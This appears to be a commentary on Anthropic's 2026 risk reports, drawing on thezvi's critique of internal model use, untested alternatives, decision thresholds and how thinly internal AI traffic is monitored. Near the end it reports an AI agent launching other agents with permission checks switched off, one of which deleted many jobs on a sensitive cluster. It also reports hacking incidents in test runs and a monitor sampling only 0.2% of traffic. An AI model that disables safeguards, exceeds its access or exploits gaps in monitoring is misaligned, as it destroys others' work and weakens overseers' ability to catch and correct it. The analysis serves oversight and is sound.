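Anthropic concluded in August that the benefits of continuing still outweighed the risks. thezvi sees some merit in those benefits but points out that the company can't be objective about them. Outside reviewers could help most by asking for the same standard of evidence for the benefits as for the risks.

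### Model 2 and the option of slowing down

Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release".

Anthropic was describing its ordinary practice and did not compare the risks of releasing and withholding the model. Readers therefore can't count Model 2 as evidence that Anthropic will hold a model back for safety reasons. Mythos is better evidence, because there the company linked the delay to the model's hacking ability.

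Customers can't use Model 2, but Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. If later models learn from that data, Model 2 could influence products that don't include it. Someone could also steal it, and the company's security measures are not meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic did treat internal use as a choice. Before giving Model 2 to more staff, it tried the model in places with better controls. The review before that first step was much shorter than a full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. thezvi objects that if the danger lies in internal use, the main review should come before staff use the model widely.

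The larger gap in both reports is in which alternatives they compare. In February, Anthropic compared continuing as a frontier company with no longer being one. There are many smaller steps between these, such as delaying each release by three months or keeping the next training run to half its planned size. If a three-month delay would keep nine tenths of the benefits and remove a third of the added risk, it might be the best option, even though continuing was better than leaving the frontier.

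OpenAI's September account of its Astra model gives readers more information on this point, since it states what the company paused and for how long. Its scope is narrower, however, because OpenAI assesses individual models against thresholds, whereas Anthropic tries to judge its activities as a whole. Google DeepMind's framework also focuses on the capabilities of individual models. It comments on wide adoption of safeguards, but that comment is not an estimate of how the company's own releases affect other companies.

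### What would change the decision

A good assessment lists the findings that would prove it wrong. Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview partly does this, in a section on observations that could change the assessment. The August report has a more precise example in its analysis of automated research. Anthropic tested whether models could find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved, leaving out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. It estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. According to thezvi, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, so two more improvements of that size would take a model past 85%.

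Anthropic also watches the pace of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made this research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. This partly answers METR's criticism that the February argument overlooked acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning, and most fears a feedback loop that would increase the effective scale of AI at least a thousandfold within a year.

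These figures show when a rating or a threshold would change, but not when the company would stop. Three ratings got worse between February and August, and the verdict did not change. That may have been correct, since a "low" risk is still small. However, Anthropic gives neither a number for "low" nor a rating at which continuing would fail the cost-benefit test. It could promise, for example, that if any danger reached "medium", it would wait for outside reviewers to report before beginning a larger training run.

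A finding can change a decision only if somebody notices it. Anthropic published how often it checks the work its models do inside the company, and some of the rates are very low. The commentary on cybersecurity points out that the incidents behind the worse misalignment rating all took place in one type of traffic, and that one monitor sampled only 0.2% of it. At that rate, a model would have to misbehave about 350 times for the monitor to have an even chance of sampling at least one case.

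Some traffic had no monitoring. In one case, an AI agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

Anthropic's search for hacking incidents in its own tests had similar trouble. After it reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether it could affirm there were no others. Anthropic has since described a fourth, which it found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. In that report, Anthropic had taken some reassurance from the lack of worrying incidents with earlier models.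 After finding the fourth incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.
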